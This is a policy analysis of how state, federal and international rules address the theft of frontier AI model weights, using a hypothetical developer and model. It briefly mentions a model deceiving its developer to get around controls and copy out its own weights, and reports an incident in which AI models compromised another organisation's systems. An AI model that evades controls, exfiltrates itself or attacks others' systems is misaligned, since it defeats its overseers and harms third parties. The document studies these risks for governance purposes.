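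Suppose a spy copies M in March and Marlow notices in April. If nobody has been hurt, Marlow doesn't have to report the theft. In December somebody uses the copy to attack a hospital and a patient dies. Marlow then has to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, which may not happen until Marlow connects the death with M. By then the state and the other developers have lost eight months in which they could have prepared. Under the EU code, Marlow would have had to report the theft within five days of noticing it in April.

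The law treats deception by a model more strictly. A developer must report that its model deceived it to get around controls if this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. Marlow might therefore have to report that M used deception while trying to copy out its own weights, but not that a spy had stolen them.

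SB 53's whistleblower protections use a wider definition of incidents, which includes those that cause damage to or loss of property. That definition affects which employees the law protects, but it doesn't add to what the company must report.

From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the companies. If the first summary mentions no stolen weights, this will be weak evidence that nobody stole any.

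### The stronger duties California dropped

California had already considered requiring developers to secure their models. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), passed the legislature in August 2024 and would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to put "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" in place before training began. The protections would have had to suit the model's risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors".

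This combined an attacker-capability target with a general duty of care. It named a class of attackers, defined by their expertise, resources and use of several methods, but left the courts to decide what protection against them was reasonable. *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, an essay written while the bill awaited the governor's decision, called the mention of these attackers the bill's biggest flaw. It warned that the bill's flaws would cost American companies money, make them less productive and help their Chinese competitors. The final bill includes the word "reasonable", which is missing from the version of the clause the essay quotes. That weakens the objection, because a developer can take reasonable measures against a leading state group even if it can't be sure of stopping one.

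SB 1047 also addressed four of the weaknesses described above. A developer's safety protocol would have had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. The attorney general could have requested the unredacted protocol. A theft of weights would have counted as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm, even if no one had been hurt yet. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year.

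Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it regulated models by size and cost rather than by where and how people used them. He warned that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

Wiener then wrote SB 53, following recommendations from a group of experts Newsom had appointed. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. The Assembly committee lists both among the provisions that lawmakers removed or reduced to address opponents' concerns. Lawmakers also made several kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm, so a company need not report every theft.

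### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law changed in a similar way after it passed. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, required a large developer to write and implement a protocol describing reasonable cybersecurity protections. These had to reduce the risk of unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors", that leads to serious harm. The developer also had to "implement appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of such harm. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a court could order a developer to change its behaviour.

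Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought it into line with California's law. Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

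The new text no longer mentions sophisticated actors or includes a separate duty to implement safeguards, which makes it less specific about security, though it is more specific about paperwork. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains almost the same list of ten subjects as SB 53, including the clause on unreleased weights. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not require audits.

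New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject. Both quoted terms differ from California's wording, and the differences could matter. If Marlow wrote only that it takes security seriously, New York's attorney general could argue that Marlow had failed to publish a compliant framework, without waiting for it to break a promise.

New York also lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services make rules that add reporting and publication requirements, if they serve safety and transparency, and that require companies to send it their frameworks. The office could require every framework to name the strongest class of attacker the company's protections are designed to stop, and to include RAND's definitions. Readers would learn much more, and the office would not be dictating any controls. It would have a weaker legal basis for requiring SL3,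 because the act's main duties concern what companies publish and whether they follow it.

Large frontier developers must also file a statement with the office before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers ownership and contact details, not security. Developers that don't file can be fined $1,000 a day. Large frontier developers also share the cost of running the scheme.

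New York's deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. But developers still have to report a theft of weights only if it causes death or injury, so the shorter deadline will rarely help other developers defend themselves against the same thief.

### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois passed a law requiring third-party safety audits of AI models, the kind of check that California removed. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes Illinois as the first state to require such audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties start a year later, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

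The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's clause on weights word for word. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework, and must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor may read the unredacted framework and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may forbid note-taking, which is reasonable because an auditor's notes on weight security would be a target for theft.

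The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The state agency and the attorney general can ask for access, but the company may redact their copies too.

The auditor checks Marlow against Marlow's own framework. The auditor can inspect the settings and transfer logs if Marlow has promised to cap outgoing data at five gigabytes a day, or confirm that some measures exist if Marlow has promised only "appropriate measures". Either way, the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether an OC3 group could steal M. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety, but the act doesn't require experience in stopping spies or criminal hackers.

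Even so, audits should make specific promises more reliable. In California, Marlow might skip its daily log reviews for years without anyone outside the company finding out, while in Illinois an auditor would probably notice at the next visit. Audits could also make companies more cautious about what they promise, unless their customers or the state press them for detail.

Illinois also lets a company comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated. To qualify, the federal text must require comparable incident reports and audits, but it doesn't have to mention the security of weights. California and New York allow this substitution only for incident reports.

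### The three laws side by side

All three laws require large frontier developers to describe their safeguards and to use them, but none prescribes a particular safeguard.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the framework duty | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework must cover on weights | How the company "approaches" their security | "In detail", how the company "handles" their security | Same as California |
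| Minimum level of protection | None | None | None |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, against the law and the company's own framework |
| Theft of weights is reportable | If it causes death or injury | If it causes death or injury | If it causes death or injury |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

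If Marlow broke the same promise in all three states, and each state treated this as one violation, the fines would total at most $3 million. A repeat would cost up to $7 million. A hardware limit on outgoing data could easily cost more than that, so a company that considered only the fines might choose to pay them. Removing the promise from the framework would be cheaper still. The laws therefore depend heavily on companies wanting to avoid the embarrassment of being caught or of publishing a weaker framework.

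### What published policies reveal about attackers

Developers' safety policies show how much a reader can learn from such documents, though a company may use a separate document to comply with SB 53.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels, so a reader can look up which attackers each recommended level is meant to stop. But Google addresses its recommendations to the whole field and may accept weaker security for its own model. The framework therefore shows which attackers Google thinks the industry should be able to stop, not which ones Google can stop today. An attorney general would also struggle to treat the recommendations as a promise.

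The industry-wide recommendations in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy have the same limitation. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is more informative because it lists attackers that the company's current safeguards do not cover. A law could require this kind of statement from every developer.

Stelling and colleagues found the phrase "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" in another company's framework. The phrase indicates that the company is thinking of opportunistic hackers, but "generally" could mean that it has nearly all of the SL2 controls or that it lacks several important ones. To prove a violation, the attorney general would have to show that the company's security was too far from SL2 for the description to be accurate.

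None of these passages is enough to tell with confidence which attackers the company's present defences would stop. Anthropic's report comes closest, because it rules some out. SB 53's ban on false or misleading claims about managing catastrophic risk is not limited to the framework, so companies have a reason to keep such statements accurate wherever they publish them.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

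Only California's law is already in force. As of early December 2026, the state does not appear to have publicly brought a case under SB 53 over the security of model weights.

In August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into a related failure, the incident in which OpenAI's models compromised systems at Hugging Face. On 29 September the state served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for information, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

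Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) gives the central allegation as OpenAI misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also reported that the suit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety.

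The case concerns what OpenAI's models did to other organisations' systems, not a theft of weights, but it could affect how developers protect their weights. Public nuisance is a general legal claim against conduct that harms the public, and it doesn't depend on what a company has promised. SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place. If the court accepts the claim, a developer with a vague framework could still face a lawsuit for endangering the public through careless security, and the $1 million limit in SB 53 would not necessarily apply.

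The state laws may also be challenged in court, because the US Justice Department set up a task force for such cases in January 2026, according to Alston & Bird.

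## Setting requirements through the US federal government

A federal law could replace the state laws or set the minimum level of protection they lack. Congress does not appear to have passed one as of early December 2026. Presidents and agencies have instead used narrower powers, such as demanding reports, controlling exports and setting terms for government contracts.

| Measure | What it does about weights | Status in December 2026 | Names a security level? |
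|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Required developers to report how they protect weights | Revoked in January 2025 | No |
| Executive Order 14141 (January 2025) | Set security terms for data centres on federal land | Revoked in July 2025 | No |
| AI diffusion rule (January 2025) | Set security conditions for weights kept abroad | Abandoned in May 2025 | No, but used existing government standards |
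| Defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 | Calls for graded security requirements for AI suppliers | In force | No |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Sets up a voluntary review of models before release | In force, with the details unpublished | Not in the order itself |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (June 2026) | Directs agencies to help industry secure data centres and advanced AI | In force | None reported |

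### Reporting: the 2023 executive order

In July 2023, leading AI companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would invest in protecting unreleased weights. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed that October, added a legal duty to report. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government obtain information from industry for national defence.

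Section 4.2 of the order required companies developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model" to tell the government who owned and held the weights. They also had to describe the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting the weights, and how they guarded the training process against sophisticated threats. The requirements initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold that California later adopted. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so the order could cover specialised models that the state laws leave out.

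Like the later state laws, the order set no minimum level of protection. But companies reported to the government, not the public, so they could describe their weaknesses without helping attackers. In the earlier example of five developers, officials could have used the reports to find the one with a 30% yearly risk of theft, though the order gave them no power to make that developer improve its security.

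The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump took office. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A reporting duty in a statute would have been much harder to remove.

### Export control: conditions for weights kept abroad

The Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, in January 2025. The rule is best known for limiting exports of AI chips, but it also required licences to export the weights of some advanced models, for the first time. It covered unreleased weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, except models weaker than the best open-weight model. The EU code of practice later made a similar exception.

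An exception allowed companies based in the United States and certain allied countries to keep weights abroad without a licence if they met the rule's security conditions. Those conditions drew on existing government standards, including FedRAMP High. Marlow, the hypothetical developer, could therefore have stored its model M in an allied country by following existing controls, though these have the gaps described earlier.

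An export rule also does not cover a copy that stays in the United States. If Marlow kept M only in Virginia, a foreign intelligence service could still try to steal it, and Marlow would not have to show the Commerce Department how it protected that copy.

The department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Companies would have had to start complying with most of it two days later, so the security conditions were never tested in practice.

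The government also imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The Congressional Research Service, without naming the model, says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. It mentions no requirements for protecting the weights, though its account is short. Suspending access stops customers from using a model, but the weights remain on the developer's servers, and a thief who can no longer use the model legally may want them more.

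### Procurement: the defence act for fiscal 2026

The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law in December 2025, comes closer to a graded standard for weights than any of the executive orders. Section 1512 requires the Defense Department to adopt a policy for the security of the AI systems it uses. Section 1513 requires the department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, and covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host that AI under contract.

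Section 1513 expressly covers model weights. The framework has to address insiders, compromised suppliers, tampering and theft, and its requirements must become stricter as the national security risk from theft or tampering rises. Congress also told the department to take into account that the most capable systems may attract the intelligence services of rival powers. Such attackers fall under OC4 or OC5, although the act uses neither label and does not mention RAND's levels.

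The act directs the department to draw on NIST's existing publications where it can, and to build on schemes such as CMMC, the department's certification programme for suppliers. This would spare contractors a second set of audits. But CMMC grew out of rules for protecting government information, so the department would have to add the controls that weights need, such as a cap on outgoing data.

Contractors do not have to follow the framework until the department writes it into its contract rules or takes similar action. The act gave the department until 16 June 2026 to update Congress on its progress. A drafter could use this section to create the first binding American requirement tied to an attacker's capability, for example by requiring suppliers of the most capable models to show that they can withstand OC4 operations.

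This approach has two limits. A company that doesn't want defence contracts can avoid the requirement. And if Marlow sold M to the department and used a more capable model only for its own research, the framework would cover M but might not cover the model a thief would want most.

Defence contracts may also be too small to persuade a company to rebuild its data centres. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the November 2026 policy proposal, puts the Pentagon's 2025 spending on quickly adopting commercial AI at nearly $200 million. That is less than half the annual revenue at which California counts a developer as large. But companies seem to value federal business for other reasons, such as prestige or the prospect of larger contracts. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep getting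 federal contracts.

The government can also attach security conditions to leases of federal land. Under Executive Order 14141, which Biden signed in January 2025, it would lease federal sites for AI data centres and require the companies to follow security standards that covered weights kept there. Trump revoked the order that July. The idea resembles Thiergart's suggestion of rewarding secure developers with cheaper electricity, since in both cases a company accepts stricter security in return for something it needs.

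### Standards and voluntary review

The government's centre for testing frontier models opened at NIST in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements did not provide for publishing test results or include every frontier developer.

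The centre's draft guidance on misuse advises developers to assess which attackers might steal a model and to manage that risk as the model becomes more capable. The guidance is voluntary and has no graded levels. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 set a higher goal, close to RAND's SL5, that data centres handling the government's most sensitive work should resist the most capable state attackers. The plan called on the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and NIST, including the centre, to write technical standards for these data centres, but did not extend the goal to commercial developers.

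Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It sets up a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber capabilities:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified test of these capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
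2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help operators of essential services strengthen their defences.

The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might not qualify. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before a model is released.

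The order mentions security only as a condition of the government's access, which must come with suitable requirements for cybersecurity, insider risk and confidentiality. Marlow could rely on these to protect M while officials test it, but they do not set a standard for how Marlow protects M the rest of the time.

The order does not specify whether "access" means a connection to Marlow's servers or a copy of the weights. Suppose M's weights have a 5% yearly risk of being stolen from Marlow, and the government stores a copy at a site with the same risk. The copy would add about 0.4 percentage points to M's risk for the year if officials deleted it after 30 days, and nearly five points if they kept it all year. A rule requiring testing on the developer's servers, or requiring officials to delete their copy on time, would avoid most of the extra risk.

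The administration finished the review framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article that calls the review a de facto licensing system, asked which models it covered and who could read it. That label seems at odds with the order's text, but a voluntary process can work like a licence if companies fear the consequences of refusing. If the framework contains security terms for weights, the public can't judge them, and developers outside the process may not be able to follow them.

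The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss important models if major developers decline to take part or if officials define "covered" narrowly. It also points out that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models would be a target for attackers. The risk would be greater if those systems also held descriptions of how each developer guards its weights, because a single break-in could expose the whole industry's defences.

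Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It directs the secretaries of defence and energy, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. This could include joint testing, shared intelligence and technical support. This help could be valuable against state attackers, whose methods the NSA knows better than any company, but the memorandum does not require developers to accept it or act on it.

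### Bills that would create security duties

Several proposals in Congress would move from voluntary review to legal duties. None appears to name a RAND level.

| Proposal | Main duty or power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Blocks deployment until a model meets safety criteria | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Transparency, assessment and security testing | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
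| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports within 72 hours and a public register of large developers | Bill |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | Six principles for laws and executive action | Outline, October 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Power to block models above a threshold of harm | Company proposal, October 2026 |

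The first of these, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar a model from consumer deployment in interstate or foreign commerce until it met the bill's criteria, as Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported. The Energy Department would run the evaluations and could ask for a model's weights. If the department took a copy, it would have to protect it at least as well as the developer protects the original.

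A rule that applies only at deployment comes too late to prevent theft before then. Suppose Marlow finishes training M in January, uses it internally and applies for approval in June. A thief would have five months to steal M before the government reviews it. Refusing approval in June would keep M from customers but not recover a stolen copy. A law meant to protect weights has to apply during training, as California's SB 1047 would have done.

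Anthropic's proposal raises a similar problem. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that a confidential draft, which Politico had obtained, would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That threshold may be sensible for stopping a release, but security requirements should depend on the harm a thief could do with the model after removing its safeguards, which may be much greater than the harm from the released version.

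The Senate negotiators took a broader approach. According to a Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), developers would have a duty of care, and the commerce secretary could demand proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. In principle, the secretary could ask Marlow how it protects M without waiting for a theft. But Marlow might answer that SL2 is reasonable because many of its competitors have reached no higher. Congress could settle this by having the secretary publish what counts as reasonable for each class of model, using RAND's levels or similar ones.

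The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has more in common with the state laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists defined terms including "large frontier developer", "frontier AI framework", "independent verification organization" and "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Someone would have to decide whether an acceptable level of mitigation includes stopping a foreign state from stealing weights. If the developer decided, the law would have the same weakness as the EU code, which lets developers choose their own Security Goal.

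According to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would cut the deadline for reporting incidents from the 15 days in the Great American draft to 72 hours. Three of the bill's four independent triggers for a "critical safety incident" require no harm. If one of those three covered stolen weights, developers would have to report a theft when they discovered it, whereas the state laws usually let them wait until someone is hurt. The bill would also create a public register of large frontier developers and make them disclose their owners. A regulator needs to know which companies hold dangerous models before it can check how well they protect them.

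*Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) describes six principles from Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. The principles are a nonbinding guide for later legislation.

### Federal override of state law

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. A federal law can set a floor, which leaves states free to require more, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. The Great American draft would override certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

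Supporters of a ceiling worry that companies will face different rules in each state. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* that a federal framework must replace the state rules because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". So far, the state rules on weights are similar. California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same clause and differ mainly on detail, audits and reporting deadlines. The problem would grow if states required particular controls, since Marlow cannot easily protect one weight store in several incompatible ways.

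Opponents fear that Congress would replace state protections with something weaker. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other groups asked for a strong federal floor that leaves states free to add to it. They want the government, not companies, to set binding standards and require independent audits. With a federal floor, if one state required SL3, Marlow would probably protect its only copy of M at SL3, so that state would in effect set the national level. Supporters of a floor may welcome this.

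The effect of an override depends on what replaces the state laws. Suppose a three-year override started on 1 January 2027 and covered the state laws on frontier developers. California's framework duty would stop after one year, New York's would not start until 2030, and Illinois's yearly audits would start two years late. If the federal law required SL3 and outside checks, weights would be better protected than under any of the three state laws. If it required only another published framework, Marlow would lose its first independent audit and the public would get little in return.

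A president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order, but the administration can challenge one in court. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that, after an order called for a national AI policy, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. That law concerns unfair decisions by AI systems, so a ruling against it would not necessarily affect state requirements to protect model weights.

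### A federal scale of hazards and safeguards

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* comes closest to proposing a government-run scale of security levels. It names no author and contains no bill text. It starts from the complaint that a few developers decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough.

Defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would work with NIST and the Energy Department's national laboratories to set hazard levels and matching safeguards, and to produce an implementation plan, within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and the agencies would test them against real incidents.

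Under the proposal, teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as examiners already do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while a model is still being built. They would test protection from theft, among other things. Their work would be limited to national security and would exclude content moderation and business decisions. They would check Marlow against a scale it did not write, unlike an auditor in Illinois, who will check the company against its own promises.

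The last part of the proposal covers AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions. Suppliers would have to carry out documented risk assessments, undergo independent tests before deployment, and report known risks and significant security incidents to the government. A company could be liable for the resulting harm if it knowingly hid a serious risk, recklessly ignored warnings, or misrepresented its system. For example, Marlow might be liable after a theft if it had told the Pentagon that its weight store could stop an OC4 group when it knew otherwise. It would be in a much better position if it had admitted the weakness, so companies would have a reason to be honest.

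The proposal specifies penalties for defence suppliers but not for civilian developers whose safeguards fall short. It does not define "most advanced", so Congress would need to set a threshold. It also does not address whether states could set stricter requirements.

The examples it takes from other industries also solve only part of the problem. The Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories reflect how much damage a release could do, and biosafety levels are mainly meant to keep pathogens from escaping by accident. Separate federal rules protect nuclear material and dangerous pathogens from theft. Marlow could therefore use an AI scale built only on hazards to judge how harmful a stolen copy of M could be, but not which attackers to expect. The agencies could fix this by specifying the type of attacker that security at each level must withstand. For example, a model that greatly assists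 cyberattacks might have to be protected against OC3 operations, and one that can automate AI research against OC4 operations.

Six months is very little time, given NIST's slow progress on its AI control overlays. The agencies could probably meet the deadline for the lower levels by adapting RAND's benchmarks, which experts broadly agree on. For the higher levels, they might have to publish the objective first and add the controls as the technology matures.

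### A national programme for SL5

In 2025, Nevo proposed that the government help build the means to reach SL5, which no company can buy today. The proposal refers to SL5 by name. The White House's National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate the programme, which would cover five areas of work over two to three years.

| Area | Example of the work | Who would do it |
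|---|---|---|
| Software | Search AI companies' code and its dependencies for weaknesses | NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| Hardware | Set up test sites for attacks on AI chips | CISA or the federal standards centre |
| People | Develop screening for staff with sensitive access | CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
| Facilities | Build small pilot data centres, then full-scale ones | Defense or Energy Department |
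| Joint operations | Attack important AI systems every three months, using real spies' methods | NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA |

Some of these tasks are difficult for any company to do alone. The government has technology for making hardware tamper-resistant that it has sometimes declined to share, and Nevo wants agencies to license or release more of it. Better screening might require changes to employment law, and Nevo cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

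The test attacks could provide much of the evidence that the SL5 standard lacks. Government teams would use physical break-ins, deception, insiders' passwords and software flaws unknown to the software's makers, and companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. Commercial testers cannot imitate a leading intelligence service in this way. But the agencies might hesitate, because using a secret flaw in a test could reveal it to the company and make it useless for spying.

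The pilot data centres would run finished models but not train new ones. The government would own the full-scale sites and operate them through partnerships with companies, much as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories. Marlow could then run M in a building it could not afford alone. It would also have to let the government control who enters, and Congress would have to decide how much control the government gets over the model itself.

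Nevo argues that developing these tools does not in itself slow AI progress, which makes the programme easier to support than an immediate requirement to reach SL5. But companies would still have too little incentive to use the tools. Nevo leaves open whether the government should eventually require companies to use them, pay companies to do so, or leave adoption voluntary.

The programme remains a proposal, though parts of the June 2026 memorandum, such as joint testing and technical support, have similar aims. Congress could connect the programme to a hazard scale by requiring developers to be ready for SL5 before a model reaches the scale's top level. The government would then have to finish the first secure sites before the requirement took effect, or developers would have nowhere to put the models it covered.

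## International commitments and how to bring the texts into line

A national law binds only the developers under its jurisdiction, so governments have also sought voluntary promises from companies in several countries. Four texts setting out such promises appeared between July 2023 and December 2024. Three mention model weights, but none specifies how strong an attacker a company should be able to withstand.

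### What each text promises

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made the earliest of these promises in July 2023, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised investment in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". They also agreed to limit access to people whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". Eight more companies accepted the same clause that September in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), and Apple joined in July 2024.

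The clause is fairly specific about access and insiders, but the standard it sets depends on the company's own practice. The insider programme has to be consistent with how the company protects its most valuable trade secrets. If Marlow, the invented developer of model M, guards its trade secrets badly, it can guard M just as badly. The clause also calls weights "core intellectual property", which leaves out the harm a theft can do to people outside the company.

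The scope was narrow too. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then released, so it did not cover GPT-4. The September text instead covered models more powerful than each signatory's own best (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The companies intended their promises to last only until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. Marlow could argue that California's SB 53 ended its promise in January 2026, even though SB 53 doesn't require an insider threat programme. Critics could reply that one state's law isn't enough, and the text doesn't settle the matter.

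The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* followed on 30 October 2023. It is voluntary guidance for any organisation that develops advanced AI. In a shorter set of principles published alongside it, the G7 calls on developers to "invest in and implement robust security controls", which "may include securing model weights and algorithms, servers, and datasets". This covers more assets than the White House text, but "may" makes each of them optional. The code goes further and encourages developers to limit access to unreleased weights and set up an insider threat programme, in language close to the White House's.

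Sixteen companies agreed to a third text at the Seoul summit in May 2024, among them Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. This text, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the promise in the White House text to invest in safeguards for weights but drops the details about access, insider detection and secure storage.

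The Seoul text adds a link between security and risk. Each company sets thresholds for intolerable risk and explains how its measures, including security controls for unreleased weights, will keep risk below them. If no measures can do that, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model. Suppose Marlow decided that a 5% yearly chance of an OC3 group stealing M was intolerable, then found it couldn't get the chance below 10%. It would have to stop developing M. But because Marlow sets the threshold itself, it could avoid this by choosing a vaguer one.

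The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which 17 Chinese companies signed that December, do not mention weights. The signatories promise to encrypt operational data, control access to it, and run regular penetration tests on their infrastructure. These measures would make weights stored on the same systems harder to steal. However, the infrastructure clause covers software and hardware used to deploy AI, so a company could leave out the computers that train its next model.

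The omission may reflect the signatories' business, since several leading Chinese developers publish their weights and the text calls for "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". A company that plans to publish a model's weights has less reason to promise to keep them secret, though it may still want to protect them until it has tested the model.

| Text | Asset | Attacker | Duty | Follow-up |
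|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Unreleased weights of models beyond a stated frontier | Insiders; no others specified | "Invest in" safeguards; limit access | None |
| G7 Hiroshima, 2023 | Weights, algorithms, servers and data sets | Insiders; no others specified | "Invest in and implement" controls | Voluntary answers to an OECD questionnaire, added later |
| Seoul, 2024 | Unreleased weights of frontier models | Insiders; no others specified | "Invest in" safeguards; explain security controls | A published safety framework by the 2025 summit |
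| China, 2024 | Training and operational data; deployment infrastructure | People who poison data; no others specified | "Encrypt" data, "enforce" access controls, test | General disclosure, with no deadline |

The Seoul frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025. Neither that summit nor the 2026 New Delhi summit appears to have added a promise about securing model weights.

### How the phrases travelled

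The Seoul text repeats the White House's 12-word phrase about safeguards for weights unchanged and also uses the G7's phrase "robust security controls". Recital 115 of the EU's AI Act repeats the G7's list of weights, algorithms, servers and data sets almost word for word. California's SB 53 kept the term "unreleased model weights", and Illinois then copied California's whole clause.

*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), issued before the Bletchley summit, describes how the UK government had encouraged developers to publish their safety policies. The Seoul signatories later promised to publish theirs, and California has since required large developers to do so by law.

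Copying the wording saved time and gave lawmakers in different countries a common term for what they wanted to protect. But the most widely copied phrase was the vaguest part of the White House commitment, because a company can "invest in" safeguards without reaching any particular level of security. The Seoul text left out the more useful details about access and insiders.

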